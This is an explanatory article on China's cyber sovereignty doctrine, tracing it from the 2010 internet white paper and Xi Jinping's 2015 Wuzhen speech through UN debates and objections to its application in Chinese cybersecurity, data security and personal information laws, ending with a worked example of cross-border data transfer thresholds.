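# China's cyber sovereignty doctrine and its extension to data and AI

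## How the doctrine arose, from the 2010 white paper to Xi's 2015 speech

Cyber sovereignty (网络主权) is the Chinese government's doctrine that a state's sovereignty extends to the networks, online activity and information within its territory. Chinese officials conclude from it that each government has the final say over the internet at home, and that governments should settle the international rules together, as equals. The doctrine took shape in public between June 2010, when China's cabinet issued a white paper on the internet, and December 2015, when President Xi Jinping placed it first among four principles in a speech in Wuzhen, Zhejiang province. Chinese lawmakers and diplomats have since applied it to data and artificial intelligence.

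The idea of sovereignty is much older than China's cyber doctrine. Creemers (2020), in *China's conception of cyber sovereignty*, defines it as supreme and exclusive political authority within a bounded territory, and dates its consolidation to seventeenth-century Europe. Under this idea, states must not interfere in each other's internal affairs, and all states are equal in law. Since the Second World War, human rights law has limited how far the rule of non-interference protects a government's treatment of its own people. Much of the dispute over the internet is about the extent of those limits.

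### Who ran the internet

The internet developed mostly outside this system. Engineers wrote its technical standards in open bodies such as the Internet Engineering Task Force, which anyone may join. But the domain name system, which turns a web address into the number of a machine, needs a centre. Its top level is the root zone, a short file that lists where computers can find ".com" or ".cn". Since 1998 ICANN, a non-profit corporation in California, has coordinated these names and numbers. Companies, engineers and civil society groups take part in ICANN alongside governments, and no government has final authority. This arrangement is called multistakeholder governance. Under multilateral governance, governments make the rules, usually through the United Nations, and consult everyone else. The usual example is the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications.

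China disliked both the limited role of governments in ICANN and the large role of the United States. ICANN worked under a contract with the US Department of Commerce, and until 2016 US officials had to approve changes to the root zone. A 2005 negotiating text from the UN's World Summit on the Information Society records that this power had "rested with a single government" for historical reasons, and includes thanks to that government for its handling of the task.

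A year later, a writer in the Chinese paper *International Financial News* warned that whoever controlled the domain name system could cut China off from the rest of the world, and that US interests dominated the body that ran it. Tai and Zhu (2022), in *A historical explanation of Chinese cybersovereignty*, count this article among the first uses of the term and note that its author feared disconnection even more than dependence. Hill (2015) made a similar complaint outside China, arguing in *The true stakes of internet governance* that the US government was the only national government with control over the internet's arrangements.

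None of this stopped China from censoring. As Tai and Zhu note, ICANN and the ITU have purely technical mandates, and national governments kept control of rules on content. China's objections to ICANN concerned dependence and rank.

### The 2010 white paper

On 8 June 2010 the information office of China's cabinet, the State Council, set out the official position in a white paper, *The Internet in China*. Most of the paper is a proud account of growth, with 384 million users by the end of 2009. The section on security includes a short passage on sovereignty. It calls the internet important national infrastructure and says that within Chinese territory it "is under the jurisdiction of Chinese sovereignty", which others should respect. It also says that foreigners and foreign organisations in China have the right to use the internet but must obey Chinese law.

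From the start, the jurisdiction that China claimed covered speech as well as cables and servers. The same part of the paper has a long list of information that nobody in China may produce or spread, including material that subverts state power, damages the honour of the state, spreads rumours or propagates "heretical or superstitious ideas".

The last part of the paper deals with international governance of the internet. It says that the networks of different countries are connected but belong to "different sovereignties". China wanted a UN internet administration body, created by democratic procedures, and equal rights for all countries in managing the internet's basic resources. Its request was fairly modest, because it sought these changes "on the basis of the current management mode". It wanted a share in running the existing system and did not propose to replace it.

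Bandurski, of the China Media Project, dates the formal introduction of the term 网络主权 to the 2010 white paper. But according to a commentary in Zhejiang Online's *习近平在第二届世界互联网大会上的演讲* (2015), the paper used a slightly different phrase, 互联网主权 ("internet sovereignty"), and 网络主权 had not yet appeared.

The white paper followed six months of disputes between China and the United States over the internet. In January 2010 Google disclosed a cyberattack from China and announced that it would stop censoring its Chinese search engine. Secretary of State Hillary Clinton then made "internet freedom" a priority of US foreign policy and singled out Chinese censorship. In March Google closed the Chinese search engine and sent users to its uncensored Hong Kong site. Tai and Zhu read the white paper as a rebuttal of Clinton because it defends the practices she attacked, though it never mentions her. They note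 that the first Chinese reply, in the *People's Daily*, accused Washington of hegemony. They regard the appeal to sovereignty, which came only in June, as an escalation.

### From the first code to the second

China next took its case to the UN, where in September 2011 the ambassadors of China, Russia, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan submitted an "international code of conduct for information security" (Li, Churkin and colleagues (2011), *Letter dated 12 September 2011 from the Permanent Representatives of China*). The code has eleven pledges, which states would take on voluntarily. They would respect each other's sovereignty and "social systems". They would help to curb information that incites terrorism or secession, or that undermines another country's stability or its "spiritual and cultural environment". They would keep other states from using their hold over core technologies to undermine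 a country's independent control of its own technology. People would have the right to seek and spread information, provided they complied with national law.

The code's ideas were as much Russian as Chinese. *An Analysis of the International Code of Conduct for Information Security* (McKune 2015) traces them to principles that Russia sent to the UN in 1999 and then developed with China in the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a regional security body that also includes Central Asian states. The Internet Governance Project's *Russia China propose UN General Assembly resolution on information security* (2011) pointed out that the preamble also borrows from the UN's World Summit on the Information Society, including the line that policy authority over public internet issues "is the sovereign right of States". In the summit text that the ITU published, that line opens a list, and the next items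 give the private sector and civil society important roles of their own. The code keeps the first item but describes companies as something for the state to "lead".

The United States rejected the code because it seemed to deny that existing law applied, according to Just Security's *International Cyber Governance*. Many Western governments also saw the code as a pretext for state control of online content.

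At a conference on cyberspace in Budapest in October 2012, Chinese diplomats proposed five principles for international cooperation, and Creemers notes that sovereignty came first. Huang Huikang, the foreign ministry's chief lawyer, told the meeting that cyberspace, although virtual, needs rules and norms, according to Xinhua's *Chinese gov't to strengthen int'l cooperation on cyber issues* (2012). Two months later, at an ITU conference in Dubai, China and Russia backed an attempt to bring the internet under international telecommunications rules, which the United States and its allies opposed. Vint Cerf, who helped design the internet's basic protocols, also opposed greater government control. *Internet Governance Is Our Shared Responsibility* (Cerf, Ryan and Senges, 2013) described a universal space that many people expected to stay open and borderless, but where governments were increasingly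 working to control what flowed through it. Tai and Zhu call Dubai a failed attempt and find no major Chinese push for institutional reform after it.

In June 2013, Edward Snowden, a former US National Security Agency contractor, began to disclose the scale of American surveillance. The disclosures made China's complaint about dominance more plausible abroad. A cable from the US Embassy in Beijing, *China Uses UN Conference to Promote Its Vision of Cyberspace* (2014), describes a vice foreign minister's opening remarks at a UN workshop in June 2014, which sharply rebuked US surveillance and promoted state sovereignty and the code.

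China also had a UN text to cite by then. In 2013, a UN panel of government experts that included Americans and Chinese had agreed that sovereignty and the norms that flow from it apply to what states do online. Its report also affirmed that international law applies, including the UN Charter. Each side cited the part it preferred. The State Department argued that the laws of war now covered cyberspace, while an analyst in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Cyberspace cannot live without sovereignty says Lu Wei* had expected China to emphasize the Charter's references to sovereignty.

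The sponsors, now six with Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan, sent the UN a revised code in January 2015. It dropped the condition that free expression must comply with national law and cited the main UN treaty on civil and political rights instead. McKune objected that the code quoted mainly the article that lets states restrict expression, and left out privacy, which the UN had been debating since the Snowden leaks. A new clause gave all states the same role in governing the internet. The revised code also replaced the old clause about states leading companies with a promise to cooperate with them. Grigsby (2015), in *Will China and Russia's Updated Code of Conduct Get More Traction*, thought this change was more of style than of substance. Grigsby guessed that the sponsors had given up on persuading the West and were courting developing countries that wanted the internet's economic benefits and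 feared its disruptive power. The sponsors gained little formally, since the 2015 UN expert group only "noted" the proposal.

### A declaration under the door

In 2014 the leadership set up the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) under Lu Wei. The agency regulates online content, and it took charge of the doctrine at home. That November it held the first World Internet Conference at Wuzhen, with about a thousand participants.

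At eleven on the last night of the conference, the organisers slid a draft "Wuzhen Declaration" under hotel room doors and asked for changes by eight the next morning (Silicon Republic, *China slides internet declaration under conference attendees hotel room doors*). Some guests had already checked out. The second of the draft's nine points called on everyone to "respect Internet sovereignty of all countries" and to refrain from using technological strength to violate it. Mueller's *Community Statement Presented at Wuzhen Summit* (2014) circulated a written objection from one delegate, Izumi Aizu of Tama University in Tokyo. Aizu wrote that the deadline went against the conference's slogan of an internet "shared and governed by all", and that the draft mentioned neither the multistakeholder approach nor the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The closing speakers did not mention the declaration.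 The Register's *Culture CLASH* (2014) printed it in full and noted that the conference had never adopted it.

Having learned from this, the organising committee issued a "Wuzhen Initiative" in its own name in December 2015, so nobody else had to agree to it. In DigiChina's translation, *Wuzhen Initiative* (2015), the text keeps respect for national sovereignty in cyberspace and adds "basic online rights" and a role for "other stakeholders".

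### Xi's speech of 16 December 2015

Xi opened that second conference in person. The official English text of his speech, Xi (2015), *Remarks by H.E. Xi Jinping President of the People's Republic of China*, has four sentences on sovereignty.

In the English version, the first two state the premise that sovereign equality, as set out in the UN Charter, covers all relations between states, "which also includes cyberspace". In the Chinese text, Xi (2015), *在第二届世界互联网大会开幕式上的讲话*, the principles and spirit of sovereign equality "should also apply" (也应该适用) to cyberspace. The English thus presents as settled law what the Chinese, more cautiously, presents as something that ought to hold.

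The third sentence lists each state's rights to choose its own path of cyber development, model of regulation and public policies for the internet, and to take part in international governance "on an equal footing". The first three rights concern domestic policy, and the last restates the old complaint about ICANN.

The fourth consists of duties. No country should pursue "cyber hegemony", a phrase Xi left undefined. Franz-Stefan Gady had argued in HuffPost the year before that party leaders applied it to the Western idea of internet freedom itself. Nor should any country interfere in another's internal affairs, or "engage in, connive at or support" online activity that undermines another's national security. The words "connive at" broaden this last duty considerably, since they cover a government that merely tolerates such activity by private people. If national security means what it meant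 in the 2010 list of forbidden information, a foreign website could count as undermining it.

Xi's other three principles were peace and security, openness and cooperation, and good order, under which he called order the guarantee of freedom. Five proposals followed:

- faster building of infrastructure, with Chinese money and technical help for developing countries
- an online platform for cultural exchange
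- growth of the digital economy, in which foreign firms were welcome as long as they obeyed Chinese law
- joint work on security, including agreed international rules and a convention against cyberterrorism
- a fairer system of internet governance, without "one party calling the shots"

In the last of these, Xi called for "a multilateral approach with multi-party participation" and named companies, engineers and individual citizens among the participants. This was closer to the multistakeholder position than the 2014 draft had been. The English wording still describes an intergovernmental approach in which other parties take part, whereas the Chinese lists multilateral and multi-party participation side by side (多边参与、多方参与).

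The speech did not name the United States, but the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's Internet Conference* (2015), published the same day, interpreted it as a message to Washington. The analysis noted that the US government accepted sovereignty as a norm but took a narrower view of how much control over content sovereignty allows. Most of the visiting heads of government on stage came from Shanghai Cooperation Organisation countries, while Western governments sent embassy staff. Xi was still citing the speech's four principles and five proposals in November 2023, according to *Xi Jinping Delivers a Video Speech at the Opening Ceremony* (2023), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

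### Why sovereignty?

Observers commonly explain the doctrine by the regime's own interests. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the US Congress, wrote that Beijing considers internet sovereignty and control of information critical to keeping the Communist Party in power. Gady thought China wanted international legal cover for the censorship it already practised, including the filtering system known as the Great Firewall.

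Tai and Zhu accept that the doctrine can serve an authoritarian state, but they ask why China framed it as sovereignty. National security and a fairer say in world institutions had been Chinese aims since 1949, and neither requires that language. They trace the choice to the mid-nineteenth century, when the concept of sovereignty reached China just as foreign powers were imposing treaties that took away its control over tariffs and exempted their citizens from its courts. Recovering lost sovereignty became the mission of both republican and Communist governments, and people justified even the introduction of Western medicine as part of it. Creemers similarly writes that the handover of German-held territory in Shandong to Japan after the First World War left China with a lasting suspicion that foreign powers used international law as a tool.

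Tai and Zhu's best evidence is that other Chinese sovereignty terms stay in academic journals until the state feels foreign pressure in the field. Chinese officials and scholars also speak of education sovereignty, currency sovereignty, cultural sovereignty and more, which Tai and Zhu call "compound sovereignties". Currency sovereignty, for example, became prominent when outsiders criticised China's monetary policy. Chinese writers also quoted Clinton as wanting information to flow "free from state sovereignty". She never said it, and Tai and Zhu take the misquotation as a sign of how readily a Chinese audience hears an attack on sovereignty.

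Their survey of official and party publications also shows that the term was used loosely. Military writers used it to mean defence against cyberattack, and foreign ministry writers used it to mean equality in international bodies. Later authors applied it to subjects ranging from independence from foreign technology to the free flow of data. If the government had been following a worked-out plan, it would presumably have settled on one meaning.

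Their counts fit the argument less well. The term did not appear in the printed *People's Daily* until 2012. It reached 44 mentions in 2016 and fell to 23 in 2017, after Lu Wei had left the CAC. A search for 网络主权 would miss the white paper's own variant of the term, so the early figures may be too low. Even so, the pattern looks more like the result of one agency's campaign than an automatic response to national memory, and Tai and Zhu themselves describe Lu as a driving force.

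Russia pressed much the same case at the UN from 1999 without China's history of unequal treaties, which favours the regime explanation. But India, a democracy, also complained that governments had no platform on which to decide internet policy "on an equal footing", in a document published by UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body. A country can therefore demand equal rank without an authoritarian regime or a century of humiliation. The regime better explains why China's version gives the state so much control over what people may say and read. Tai and Zhu's historical explanation is most convincing on the choice of word, and on why the government could win credit at home by presenting control, often unpopular with Chinese users, as a defence of the nation.

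## What rights the doctrine claims for states, and the objections to them

Xi's 2015 speech named several rights but defined none of them. Chinese officials and scholars did most of the defining over the next six years. In March 2017 the government issued its International Strategy of Cooperation on Cyberspace. Writing in 2020, Creemers considered its discussion of sovereignty the most elaborate in any policy document. The China Institute of Contemporary International Relations, the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences and Wuhan University published a scholars' paper, *Sovereignty in Cyberspace*, in 2019 and a second version in 2020. China then gave the UN a statement of its views that repeats much of the scholars' text word for word. CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Estonia, dates the statement to December 2021 in its *National position of the People's Republic of China (2021)*.

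### Four rights

China defines sovereignty in cyberspace as a state's "internal supremacy and external independence" over the infrastructure, entities, activities, data and information within its territory. Scholars added data to the 2019 definition a year later.

Independence is the right to choose a path of cyber development, a model of governance and internet policies without outside interference. The scholars cite as an example Vietnam's 2018 cybersecurity law, which prohibits distorting historical facts, undermining ethnic unity and offending religious belief online.

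Equality is the right to take part in global governance on the same footing as other states and to write the rules jointly. Since only states hold this right, it matters which governments are treated as states. Taiwan's government used to sit as an equal in ICANN's committee of governments, which was one reason China boycotted ICANN's meetings from 2001 to 2009. As Creemers recounts, China agreed to send a representative once ICANN promised to call Taiwan "Chinese Taipei" and to introduce web addresses in non-Western scripts more quickly.

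Jurisdiction is the right to make laws for everything in the definition, to administer it and to try cases about it. This claim grew the most between versions. The 2019 version said only that a state could ask other countries for judicial help against harmful activity on their soil. The second version, in 2020, claimed jurisdiction over specific activities abroad that have a "genuine and substantial connection" to the state, and China kept this claim in 2021. The scholars' example is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers some processing of personal data outside Europe. Yet the same paper condemns unnamed countries for "long-arm jurisdiction". It also requires jurisdiction abroad to be "necessary and reasonable" and to follow recognised principles of international law, but it does not specify who decides whether a country has met these conditions.

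Defence is the right to build cyber security and take lawful measures against outside infringement. The 2019 paper called it "self-defense", which under the UN Charter is a response to armed attack. The later texts use the broader word "defence". The scholars cite the example of Russia's 2019 law to keep the Russian internet running when it cannot reach servers abroad.

China also divides cyberspace into four layers and claims different rights for states in each. States may set their own technical standards but must keep the internet interoperable. They have much more freedom to control content. They may restrict information that "infringes upon public interests" and stop overseas organisations from spreading distorted facts that seriously damage national security. The text lets each state decide which facts are distorted.

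### Four duties

The 2019 paper had general principles but no list of duties. The 2020 version added four, which China repeated to the UN with some changes:

- Non-infringement: no state may enter another's networks without permission or spy through them, for example by mass surveillance.
- Non-intervention: no state may "support or allow" separatists to use digital technology against another country's territorial integrity. A government that let a Uyghur exile group campaign from a website on its soil could be in breach.
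- Due diligence: no state may knowingly let others use its territory for activity that harms another state's security. A government that learned of an attack from a local data centre and did nothing would be in breach, but one that knew nothing would not.
- Protection: each state must protect the lawful rights of people and organisations under its jurisdiction, for example in their personal data, and promote openness and freedom "while ensuring order".

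China's submission to the UN made the duty of non-infringement much wider. The scholars had forbidden unauthorised access only to critical infrastructure and systems closely tied to a country's vital interests, but the submission covers any of a country's digital infrastructure. This standard is demanding for China too. Creemers notes that American pressure over cyber espionage led to a 2015 agreement in which both governments promised not to conduct or condone it.

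The 2017 strategy also included a duty not to use a technological advantage to undermine the security of another country's supply chain. American export bans on the Chinese manufacturers ZTE and Huawei later showed why China cared about this. The 2021 submission included a similar clause against blocking "important network resources".

### Whom the doctrine opposes

Creemers finds three simpler principles beneath the official wording, and each has its own opponent.

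The doctrine gives governments sovereign rights against other governments. This claim is a response to those who treat online openness as a universal value, including governments that might fund software to get around censorship. Creemers reads it as a rejection of universal rights to free expression and access to information. Under the doctrine, states are also free to subsidise their own technology firms and screen foreign products.

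The doctrine also claims authority for governments over all non-state actors, domestic or foreign. This conflicts with multistakeholder governance as practised in ICANN and the Internet Engineering Task Force. China accepts a consultative role for other parties, but Creemers cautions against overstating it, because many Chinese industry associations answer to ministries or have senior officials appointed by the Communist Party.

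The doctrine also holds that no state should outrank another. This principle opposes the US position and wins China allies. Creemers sees signs that many countries at least partly agree in the support for the Chinese and Russian proposals at the ITU in 2012 and in the 2018 votes for a new UN working group on state behaviour online.

### Can a cyber operation breach sovereignty?

Nearly all governments accept that sovereignty applies online, but they disagree about its legal effect. International law already forbids the use of force and coercive intervention in another state's affairs, but most hacking is neither. If sovereignty is a binding rule, a hack that is neither can still be unlawful, and the state behind it is responsible. If sovereignty is only a principle from which other rules derive, the victim has to show that the hack broke one of those rules.

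The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, which a group of legal experts published in 2017, took the view that sovereignty is a rule. Its defenders cited judgments of the International Court of Justice, and the UN Security Council's reference to a violation of sovereignty after Israeli agents seized Adolf Eichmann in Argentina in 1960. Britain rejected this view in 2018. Lahmann (2021), in *On the Politics and Ideologies of the Sovereignty Discourse in Cyberspace*, sets out the main Western positions, to which China's own can now be added:

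| Position | Is sovereignty a binding rule? | What breaches it |
|---|---|---|
| Britain (2018) | No | Nothing, unless the act also breaks another rule |
| US Defense Department (2020) | Not one that every infringement breaks | Left open |
| *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, the Netherlands, Finland | Yes | Physical damage or substantial loss of function; interference with inherently governmental functions |
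| France (2019) | Yes | Unauthorised entry into French systems, or any effect on French territory by digital means |
| China (2021) | Yes | Unauthorised entry, disruption or damage, or "undermining" exclusive sovereign rights |

Germany, Austria and the Czech Republic also treat sovereignty as a rule. China calls it a "legally binding principle" but adds that infringing it is a wrongful act, so in effect China treats it as a rule too, and its position is closer to France's than Britain's is.

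During the 2018 American midterm elections, US Cyber Command cut the internet access of the Internet Research Agency, a Russian "troll farm" in St Petersburg. If the Americans entered Russian systems to do this, the operation was wrongful on the French or Chinese view, unless they could justify it as a response to an earlier wrong. On the British view, it was wrongful only if it broke a rule other than sovereignty. Lahmann notes that Cyber Command offered no legal justification.

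China and the Western supporters of a sovereignty rule differ most over its scope. Lahmann argues that China and Russia are mainly worried about information. Under the code of conduct they sent to the UN, a flow of data could violate sovereignty without any intrusion if its purpose was to undermine a country's stability. In 2019 Russia treated YouTube broadcasts of anti-government protests as interference of this kind. China's 2021 list of wrongful acts does not mention content, but it includes "undermining" a state's exclusive rights, which is broad enough to cover content. Lahmann prefers to treat sovereignty as a principle from which narrower rules are derived, partly because he fears that authoritarian governments could use the Western version of the rule for their own ends.

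In *China’s Positions on International Rules-making in Cyberspace* (2021), China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs also called for new legal instruments, perhaps starting with cyberterrorism, and for "prudence" in applying the laws of armed conflict online.

### Human rights

McKune and Ahmed (2018) make the human rights objection about as strongly as anyone in *The Contestation and Shaping of Cyber Norms Through China's Internet Sovereignty Agenda*. They searched two Chinese academic databases and chose ten texts by academics, military officials and regulators. They conclude that the core of the doctrine is the regime's absolute control over what its population experiences online. One of their sources, Ye Zheng, a scholar affiliated with the Chinese military, warned that if China gave up internet sovereignty, it would lose control over the guidance of public opinion and unrest would follow.

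In *A Three-Perspective Theory of Cyber Sovereignty* (2017), Hao Yeli, a retired Chinese major general, addresses this objection and two others. She argues that freedom online needs order and that only states can provide it. In her account, China was forced to build the firewall by foreign threats, above all the "color revolutions" that she thinks endanger developing countries with weak cyber capabilities. She argues that nobody would ask a country under daily terrorist attack to dissolve its army. She expects China to "scale down the firewall" as trust grows and filtering becomes more accurate.

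The comparison with terrorism assumes that the content China blocks is a form of attack, which critics dispute. The firewall blocks critical foreign news and sites that support Tibetan or Uyghur causes, and few people outside the Chinese government would call these an attack. Creemers's account also does not suggest that the firewall is shrinking, since its operators have kept upgrading it, partly to defeat software that bypasses it.

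A better reply is that human rights law itself allows limits on speech, but only under certain conditions. Under Article 29 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, a limit must have a basis in law and serve only certain purposes, such as respect for the rights of others. Sovereignty determines which government may impose a limit, but not whether the limit meets these conditions. The "public interests" standard in China's submission is much looser.

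### Fragmentation

If every state has final authority over its part of the internet, there may be no single internet left. Hao answers by dividing sovereignty into three levels. In her view, infrastructure is the bottom level, where states should give up some authority for the sake of common standards and connection. Platforms and services are the middle level, where the balance should vary with local conditions. The political system, law and ideology are the top level, where sovereignty is "unchallengeable". She warns against making the top level too large.

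China's official position is similar. China told the UN that states should "prevent fragmentation of the Internet", and the 2020 scholars' paper denies any wish to seal cyberspace off or break it up. China's technical practice is mostly consistent with this. Creemers finds that China has kept its networks interoperable with the rest of the world. Lahmann writes that Russia and Iran have taken steps towards physical separation, while China has mostly filtered content on shared infrastructure.

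But the scholars' denial fits badly with their own examples. According to Lahmann, the Russian law they cite as good practice prepared the way for physically separating Russia's networks. A common technical standard is also of limited use to someone who cannot open the page. The objection is weak if fragmentation means incompatible networks, but strong if it means that people in different countries see different content online.

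### Everyone who is not a government

Hao responds to the charge that the doctrine shuts out companies, engineers and civil society by saying that governments are stakeholders too. She argues that multilateral and multistakeholder governance suit different levels, and she objects only to excluding governments from major decisions.

This is reasonable as far as it goes, and ICANN's defenders could accept much of it. However, Hao is inconsistent about the middle level, the application level. She first says that sovereignty there can be transferred and more parties can join in, then insists that governments must lead at both "the core and application levels". The application level includes platforms and services, so governments would lead where most people use the internet, and other parties would keep a real share of authority mainly over cables and standards.

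### The argument that the West does it too

Chinese writers often respond to all three objections by accusing Western governments of hypocrisy. Creemers reports that they count both the GDPR and the American build-up of military cyber forces as exercises of sovereign power. Hao adds the Privacy Shield, a 2016 EU-US agreement on transfers of personal data that followed the Snowden leaks. The scholars' paper cites the EU's call for "technological sovereignty" in February 2020.

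The argument is a good reply to anyone who still thinks governments should stay out of the internet. Lahmann, who is critical of the Chinese position, agrees that the EU's "digital sovereignty" echoes it, because both seek control over technology that a country depends on. He also mentions an American critic who called the European court's application of the GDPR to the United States "judicial imperialism".

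Comparing the firewall with the GDPR does less to defend censorship, because the firewall limits what people may read, whereas the GDPR limits what organisations may do with people's data. Both are exercises of sovereignty, but that does not settle whether either is justified.

### Disagreement inside China

Hao's willingness to transfer sovereignty is one Chinese view among several. *China's Solution to Global Cyber Governance* (Zeng, Stevens and Chen, 2017) analyses the domestic Chinese debate over "internet sovereignty". Creemers cites it for the finding that there is considerable debate within China about what the doctrine implies for particular questions of law and policy.

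The official texts are more consistent than the debate behind them. In the texts that McKune and Ahmed collected, some authors draw China's cyber borders around internet infrastructure, one adds Chinese domain names, and another includes the core networks of finance, energy and transport. As of 2018 the government had not definitively said where the borders lie. In 2014 Ye Zheng and Zhao Baoxian, both affiliated with the military, called for "attack-centered cyber combat measures", which is hard to reconcile with the duty of non-infringement that China later put to the UN.

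### The UN review of December 2025

The World Summit on the Information Society (2003 and 2005) and its 20-year review both produced wording that each side can quote. The UN General Assembly's *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* (2025) reaffirms the value of "multi-stakeholder cooperation and engagement" in one paragraph and the sovereign equality of all states in the next. It also restates that people have the same rights online as offline, including the right to seek and receive information "regardless of frontiers". States adopted the document by consensus on 17 December, according to the ITU's *WSIS+20 Review*, so China did not block this language.

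The main institutional change was to make permanent the Internet Governance Forum, the UN's annual multistakeholder meeting on internet governance, as CADE's *UN member states adopt WSIS+20 outcome document* reports. This was a limited win for the multistakeholder side, because the forum has no formal decision-making power, as Afnic, which runs France's .fr domain, points out.

The RCC, a regional communications body, listed a stronger multilateral approach to internet governance among the review's outcomes. But an adviser to the review, writing in APC's *The World Summit on the Information Society* in November 2026, thought it had largely kept the existing arrangements and the commitment to multistakeholder participation. He called the resolution mostly "rhetorical and aspirational" and said that nothing more was feasible. His reading fits the text better, since the paragraph on sovereign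 equality also calls for the participation of "Governments and other stakeholders".

The dispute over who may take part has continued in the UN's new permanent forum on cyber security. UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security* summarises the forum's first substantive meeting, in July 2026, where states were still divided over objections to accrediting non-state organisations. Some governments complained that the objections kept out needed expertise. Others replied that the objections were allowed under the rules and helped to keep politics out of the discussions.

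## How Chinese law applies the doctrine to networks, data and AI

China applies cyber sovereignty at home without waiting for other governments to accept it. Creemers sorts the domestic measures into three strategies. Territorialisation keeps companies, activities and data on Chinese soil, where the state's jurisdiction is hard to dispute. Indigenisation replaces foreign technology with Chinese products. Investment funds the research, training and subsidies that Chinese suppliers need to catch up.

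The Great Firewall is the best-known example of territorialisation. Its hardware sits mainly at the international gateways, the few points where China's networks meet the rest of the world, and it has filtered traffic there since the late 1990s. It blocks pornography, political sites, and social networks that played a part in the Arab Spring. People get around it with virtual private networks (VPNs), which carry encrypted traffic to a server abroad. The *Digital Rights Report* (2026), from the advocacy group Human Rights in China, describes leaked documents according to which the firewall's operators can now identify which VPN someone is using.

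Licensing has kept foreign services out as well. From 2000 the government required licences for online services, and later rules barred foreign firms from online news, publishing and video. Creemers reports that only a handful of the 100 most used mobile apps in China in 2017 came from foreign companies. The government therefore deals mostly with Chinese firms, which it trusts more on political matters.

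Replacing foreign technology was harder. In 2014 a party journal reported that 82% of China's servers and 95.6% of its operating systems were foreign. That year Microsoft announced the end of support for Windows XP, which most Chinese computers still ran, and China responded by banning Windows 8 from government systems. Creemers judged in 2020 that Chinese operating systems and semiconductors still lagged far behind.

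### The Cybersecurity Law

The Cybersecurity Law of 2016, in force since June 2017, names the doctrine outright. In the translation by a Georgetown University research centre, CSET's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), Article 1 lists "cyberspace sovereignty" among the things the law is meant to safeguard. The phrase creates no duty by itself, but several later articles give it effect:

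- Article 13 forbids using networks to incite subversion or separatism, damage the nation's reputation or spread false information that disrupts social order.
- Article 37 requires a national security review when operators of critical infrastructure buy technology that may affect national security.
- Article 52 tells regulators to have prohibited information from abroad blocked.
- Article 60 allows restrictions on communications in a particular region during a major emergency, with the State Council's approval.

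The government has sometimes stopped short of what the doctrine would allow. In 2016 the industry ministry proposed requiring any domain name with network access inside China to be registered with a Chinese provider. Many readers thought this would make every foreign website in China unlawful, and the ministry dropped the clause. The final rules, issued in 2017, required companies that manage or sell domain names in China to keep their systems there.

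Putting the law into practice also took years. In *China's Cybersecurity Regime*, Creemers (2022) found considerable but uneven progress. He attributed the unevenness to rivalry between agencies, political difficulties and the task of fitting a comprehensive security system onto networks already in use.

### Keeping data in China

Article 39 of the Cybersecurity Law (Article 37 before the 2025 amendments) contains the main data localisation duty. Operators of critical information infrastructure must store in China the personal information and "important data" that they collect or generate there. Critical information infrastructure covers systems in fields such as energy, finance and communications whose failure could seriously endanger national security or the public. An operator that needs to send the data abroad must first pass a security assessment.

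Lawmakers struggled to decide which data the localisation rule should cover. According to Creemers, a July 2015 draft covered "citizens' personal information", while the final text also covers foreigners' data. Drafters changed "important data" to "important business data" and back again, but did not define it. In April 2017 the CAC proposed extending localisation to every "network operator", which would have included almost any company with a network. It never adopted the proposal, partly because of disagreement within the government and partly because of opposition at the World Trade Organization, led by the United States and Japan.

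The Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, lists protecting "national sovereignty, security and development interests" among its aims, referring to sovereignty in general rather than cyber sovereignty. Under Article 36, nobody in China may give data stored there, however trivial, to a foreign court or law enforcement agency without the Chinese authorities' approval. This can conflict with America's CLOUD Act of 2018, which lets US authorities demand data from US providers wherever they keep it. A US provider that received such a demand for data on a server in Shanghai would need Beijing's approval to comply. If Beijing refused, the provider would have to break either Chinese or US law.

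The Personal Information Protection Law followed in November 2021. Its opening article refers to people's rights in their data and not to sovereignty, but the law also applies to companies abroad that handle the data of people in China to sell to them or analyse their behaviour. It covers a game studio in Seoul with paying players in Shanghai, for example, even if the studio has no office in China. If a foreign company harms Chinese citizens' data rights or China's national security, the CAC can restrict or ban the supply of personal information to it.

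### From territory to effects

The newer provisions in the two 2021 laws depend on whom an activity affects, whereas localisation rules depend on where data is. The Data Security Law covers any data processing abroad that harms China's national security, its public interest or its citizens' rights.

Economic concerns were one reason for the change. Foreign businesses had warned that localisation could isolate China from digital trade, and Chinese scholars thought the rule disproportionate. Chinese technology companies were expanding abroad, where other governments might impose the same rule on them. Localisation also did little to control foreign companies that collected data on Chinese users from their own servers abroad. Chinese legislators had studied the EU's GDPR, which already applied to companies abroad in much the same way.

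Rivalry with the United States was another reason. Both 2021 laws let China retaliate against countries that discriminate against it over data. In January 2021 the Ministry of Commerce gave itself the power to forbid compliance with foreign laws whose reach into China it considers unjustified. The State Council's 2026 work plan includes further regulations against "undue extraterritorial jurisdiction" by foreign countries, according to National Law Review's *China’s 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026).

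An amendment in force since 1 January 2026 extends the 2016 law to anything done abroad that endangers China's cybersecurity. The change was gradual, since the law already covered foreigners who attacked China's critical infrastructure. Library of Congress' *China* (2026) explains that sanctions such as freezing assets still require "grave consequences". A freeze also requires assets in China, so a foreign company with no staff or property there has little to lose under these provisions except its access to Chinese users.

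### Sending data abroad: a worked example

China eased its rules on exporting data for most companies while its claims abroad grew. The Personal Information Protection Law gives companies three main ways to send personal data out of the country: passing a CAC security assessment, obtaining certification from an approved body, or signing the CAC's standard contract with the recipient. In March 2024, new CAC provisions on cross-border data flows raised the thresholds that determine which route a company needs.

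Suppose a retailer in Shanghai sends its customers' names and purchase histories to a marketing team in Singapore. The retailer is not a critical infrastructure operator, and none of the data is "important" or sensitive, as health records would be. The retailer sent no data abroad the year before, and it holds data on fewer than a million people until its final stage of growth.

| People whose data it has sent abroad since 1 January | Before March 2024 | Since March 2024 |
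|---|---|---|
| 80,000 | Standard contract or certification | None of the three |
| 150,000 | Security assessment | Standard contract or certification |
| 1.2 million | Security assessment | Security assessment |

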